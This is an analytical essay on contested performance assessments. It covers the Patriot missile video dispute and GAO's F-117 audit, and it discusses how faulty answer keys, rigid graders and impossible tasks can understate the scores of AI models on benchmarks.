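Their later work examined 32 attempts to intercept up to 17 Scuds. Twenty-four were clear misses, and in the other eight a fireball covered the warhead. For those eight attempts, and for 12 more Scuds whose engagements were not on film, they judged the outcome by what happened next, such as a flash on the ground. They scored 28 of the 29 engagements as failures and left one open because that Scud might have landed outside the defended area.

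### GAO's letter and the physicists' review

GAO's *Postol's Video Analysis* (1992), a letter of 1 October to a member of Congress, concluded that the videos were not a reliable way to count hits and misses. Experts had told GAO that the cameras were too slow, since test ranges film Patriot at 120 to 250 frames per second, and that a single camera cannot measure miss distance. Some tapes might also have mixed different engagements. Postol's fireballs were about 100 metres across, while a daytime test-range photograph showed a fireball about 10 metres across.

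The letter is weaker evidence than it looks. GAO collected opinions, including some from the Army and from companies that built or tested Patriot, and stated that it "did not perform a technical review of the videos". It also set out to determine whether the videos could conclusively prove that Patriot hit no Scuds. Postol reported two hits and a possible third, so the answer was bound to be no. That may be why GAO could write that the Pentagon and Postol generally agreed with its findings.

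Sullivan and colleagues, six physicists whose review grew out of a panel of the American Physical Society, examined the method itself. They immediately rejected five of nine common criticisms, including those about slow cameras and flat pictures, because the three-step rule already allowed for them. The odd size of the fireballs did not matter either, because Lewis and Postol had not used fireball size as a scale. Zimmerman had used it that way, but he had withdrawn that analysis by May 1993.

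It was harder to establish whether the bright dot in the films was the warhead and whether the flashes on the ground were warheads exploding. The dots took about ten seconds to fall from 11 kilometres, as a warhead would, while an empty fuel tank would take 25 to 50 seconds. The physicists also found the flashes consistent with burning explosive. They concluded that the footage flatly contradicted the Army, whose own figures showed only 18 failures in all 44 engagements. Lewis and Postol had at least 26 failures, even after removing possible duplicates and the open case.

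However, the physicists had not measured the tapes themselves, and they could not fully explain why the warheads glowed so brightly. One of the six, O'Dean Judd, had reservations about whether the bright dot was the warhead, though he supported the overall conclusion that the videos were useful.

### The engineers' reply

Zimmerman and two Raytheon engineers, Stein and Kantelis, answered the review in the same journal. Their *Response to Science & Global Security Article* (1999) sorted the 29 engagements by the best reason for calling each a failure.

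| Best reason for calling it a failure | Engagements | Reply by Stein and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Extensive damage on the ground | 8 | Accepted |
| Every Patriot on film clearly missed | 4 | The Army had physical evidence of success in two |
| A bright dot left the fireball on the same path | 3 | A few pellets could disable a warhead without deflecting it |
| A flash on the ground | 12 | The impact alone could cause a flash |
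| Other | 2 | Unsupported |

Critics argued that under Lewis and Postol's rules, an intercept could hardly ever count as a success unless the Patriot blew the Scud to pieces. In one case that supports the critics, a Patriot's fireball covered a Scud, the Scud's appearance changed, no flash followed, and searchers found the warhead unexploded. Lewis and Postol still scored it as a failure because they thought the Patriot's pellets were unlikely to disable the fuse without setting off the explosive in front of it. That may be right, but "unknown" would have been a safer score.

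Stein and colleagues also constructed a successful interception that would look like a clear miss. In their example, the Patriot crosses the Scud's path at 30 degrees and the camera points within seven degrees of that path. Each 33-metre step then looks only about four metres long on the screen, but a sideways gap of 15 metres does not shrink, so it looks like almost four steps. The geometry is correct, and it shows that the three-step rule can fail. But the example cannot explain away 24 misses, because it needs a slow Scud and a viewing angle that Sullivan and colleagues said was rare, since only one of the 32 attempts came close to being filmed head-on.

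Most of the disagreement is about whether the flashes were exploding warheads. If they were, the footage contains 19 failures with a flash or serious ground damage, already one more than the Army admitted for the whole war. If they were not, only the eight damaging Scuds are beyond dispute, and the Army's figures could be right. An intact Scud hits the ground with about 2,700 megajoules of energy, more than the 1,100 its warhead releases by exploding. But a warhead that has broken off hits with only about 74 megajoules, and most of the Scuds appear to have broken up.

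Lewis and Postol had film of flashes from eight Scuds known to have caused casualties or damage, but film of only one known dud, which made no flash. Film of more duds would have allowed a much better test. Most of the flashes were probably explosions. The footage therefore supports a low success rate, but not Postol's suggestion that the rate may have been zero.

The engineers were also right about a misquotation that matters to anyone who quotes the 9 percent. They said GAO never called its evidence that about four warheads were destroyed "strong." GAO had written of the "strongest" evidence, which leaves open how good the evidence was for the rest.

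### The argument from low casualties

Patriot's defenders also pointed to the low death toll in Israel, where 38 Scuds directly killed only two people. In *Why were Casualties so low?*, Fetter, Lewis and Gronlund (1993) estimated how many deaths to expect without Patriot, starting from the German V-2 missiles that hit London in 1944 and 1945.

| Step | Expected deaths |
|---|---|
| Average for a V-2 in London | 4.8 per missile |
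| Adjusted for Tel Aviv's denser population and the Scud's smaller warhead | 3.3 per missile |
| Adjusted for a few minutes' warning | 1.6 per missile |
| Applied to the roughly ten Scuds that exploded in populated areas | 16 in total |

The second row implies about 125 deaths from 38 missiles, and the last row implies only 16. Differences in buildings could explain much of the remaining gap. In London, a V-2 wrecked about one-eighth the area among reinforced concrete buildings, which were common in Tel Aviv, that it did among brick terraces. Luck also helped, since one Scud hit the only empty lot in a crowded neighbourhood.

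The estimate does not rule out that Patriot saved lives, because any warheads it destroyed would otherwise have added to the count of ten explosions. But Patriot cannot have been the main reason for the low death toll. Even the Army claimed only about seven successes in Israel, and stopping seven of 38 missiles would not reduce 125 deaths to two.

Comparing the attacks before and after Patriot arrived does not settle the question. Fetter and colleagues found that direct casualties rose from 4.7 to 6.6 per missile, while the number of seriously damaged apartments fell from 40 to 34. Stein and colleagues calculated that casualties and destroyed buildings fell by 33 to 57 percent, depending on the statistics used. With so few missiles, the answer depends on which measure is used. The engineers correctly pointed out that Fetter and colleagues had claimed less than Postol. Fetter and colleagues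 had found no evidence that Patriot reduced the damage, which is not the same as finding evidence that it failed.

### Objections to GAO's air campaign report

GAO's audit of the air war, which revised the F-117's hit rate from 80 percent down to between 41 and 60 percent, drew a different kind of objection. GAO had also concluded that it was wrong to call expensive aircraft generally more capable than cheap ones, and that the war had not fully confirmed the advantages of guided weapons. The Air Force Association, which campaigns for air power, attacked the report in *GAO Launches a Dud* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 1996).

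The magazine pointed out that commanders had sent the stealthy F-117s and the guided bombs against the hardest targets. F-117s flew 2 percent of the combat missions but attacked more than 40 percent of the strategic targets. Kenneth Bacon, a Pentagon spokesman, made the same point in a July 1997 remark reprinted in Air & Space Forces Magazine. He said that GAO had made "very strange comparisons" and likened them to treating a baseball player who hits .350 in high school as the equal of one who hits .350 in the National League.

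Paul Kaminski, the Pentagon's head of acquisition, objected that GAO had credited damage by averaging the results of all strikes between two damage assessments. Suppose an F-117 destroys a bunker on Monday, F-16s bomb the rubble on Tuesday, and analysts first see photographs on Wednesday. If Kaminski described the method correctly, both types of aircraft would get equal credit.

These are good objections to GAO's conclusions about cost and capability. A fair comparison between aircraft would need similar targets, and commanders understandably did not assign aircraft at random. But neither objection changes the F-117's corrected hit rate, because a bomb that missed a difficult target still missed. GAO calculated that rate from the wing's own records of its bombs.

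In defense of precision, the magazine also noted that destroying a target had taken 9,000 bombs in the Second World War and 176 in Vietnam, but only 2.2 guided weapons in the Gulf, where planners sent some as spares. These figures are a strong case for buying guided bombs, but they do not support the slogan "one target, one bomb".

In a March 1996 letter that GAO printed with the report, the Pentagon partly agreed with all three recommendations. It did not dispute GAO's hit rate for the F-117, though it sent technical corrections separately. Both the Pentagon and GAO thought the aircraft had done well even at the corrected rate. The F-117 could still be a great advance on earlier bombers with a hit rate well below the one the Pentagon had reported to Congress.

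One of the magazine's complaints was that readers could not check the audit. The 1996 public summary contained almost no supporting data. GAO published a fuller version in June 1997, after the Pentagon declassified about 85 percent of the material it had originally kept secret.

### Tests that make an AI model look worse

Wrong answer keys can lower a model's score on a question-and-answer benchmark, much as SWE-bench Verified's faulty tests did for coding.

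In July 2025 FutureHouse, a non-profit research laboratory, estimated that published research contradicted about 29 percent of the official answers to the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard academic questions. In a review by the benchmark's makers, which also covered health questions, experts disagreed with about 18 percent of the official answers. If a model correctly answered 90 percent of the questions whose official answers were right, and never matched a wrong official answer, it would score about 64 percent by the first estimate and 74 percent by the second.

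How the makers chose questions helps explain such a high error rate. They kept only questions that leading models had got wrong, and a correct answer is marked wrong if the answer key is mistaken. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong keys, and the models can answer 80 percent of the other 950. The filter keeps 190 sound questions and all 50 faulty ones, so the share with wrong keys rises from 5 percent to about 21 percent.

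A grader can also reject a correct answer because of its wording. When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, Artificial Analysis tested the models and got lower scores than Meta had announced on two multiple-choice benchmarks. The models often wrote "The best answer is A", which the grading program did not recognise as an answer. Artificial Analysis had already published a principle against penalising models for formatting, so it changed the program, reran the scoring and reproduced Meta's figures. Its overall score rose from 36 to 43 for Llama 4 Scout, the smaller model, and from 49 to 50 for Maverick. The same launch had also given Maverick an inflated leaderboard score.

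An evaluator can also understate a model's ability by setting tasks that cannot be completed under the test's conditions. *The Illusion of Thinking*, published by Apple researchers in June 2025, reported that reasoning models failed completely once puzzles became complex enough. One puzzle, the Tower of Hanoi, requires moving a stack of *n* discs between pegs, which takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Fifteen discs take 32,767 moves, too many to list within Apple's length limit. Another puzzle asked the model to ferry pairs of people across a river under certain rules. It has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, but Apple counted the models' answers as failures.

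Alex Lawsen, a researcher who pointed out these faults in a widely shared comment, later acknowledged mistakes in his own text. His main objections were sound, but they weaken the claim of a total collapse on the largest puzzles more than the claim that accuracy fell as the puzzles grew. The models had already begun to fail on smaller puzzles that were solvable and had solutions short enough to write out in full. All these models are now long out of date.

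A weak scaffold has a similar effect, which may have occurred in CAISI's test of DeepSeek's model. A fairly scored success shows that a model can do a task, but a failure may only show that the model couldn't do it with the tools and time it was given. An evaluator who gets a low score should therefore try a better scaffold and a larger budget, and report whether the score was still rising when the budget ran out.

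### Deciding between two assessments

Sharing raw data does more than anything else to settle a dispute. In March 1994 the American Physical Society offered to study the Patriot footage together with the Army's secret records. The Pentagon replied in May that another review would not add significantly to what it knew. So while Stein and colleagues could cite Scud debris with holes from Patriot fragments, outsiders could not check which engagement each piece came from. Secrecy can be justified, but a party that keeps its evidence secret cannot expect others to give that evidence full weight.

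The assessor should fix the scoring rule before seeing the results and be able to describe what a success would look like. Lewis and Postol chose their three-step limit after watching the films. This did little harm, because no attempts fell between an overlap and three steps, so any limit in that range would have given the same count. Their treatment of the unexploded warhead is more worrying, as is the Army's opposite habit of counting an engagement without reported damage as a kill. It also helps to test a rule on cases with a known answer, as METR did when it gave maintainers human-written patches that their projects had already accepted.

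Stated uncertainty is another good sign. GAO gave a range for the F-117 and explained the assumptions behind each end, so a critic who disputed some of the hits could recalculate it. A single figure gives critics much less to check, and a range is not much better if the auditors never revise it when someone finds an error.

A published reply from the audited party shows what is still in dispute. The most useful replies concede something. Stein and colleagues accepted eight Patriot failures, and Sullivan and colleagues rejected Lewis and Postol's explanation for the Scuds' glow but defended their method. Lewis and Postol replied again in 2000, eight years into the exchange. The two sides never agreed, but by then readers could see that the dispute was largely about the flashes.

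A second audit is most useful when it collects or measures something new. GAO's October 1992 letter added opinions about the Patriot films, and the physicists' review added a careful check of the reasoning, but neither measured the films again. By contrast, anyone could download Llama 4, ask it the same questions and read the answers that the original grader had rejected.
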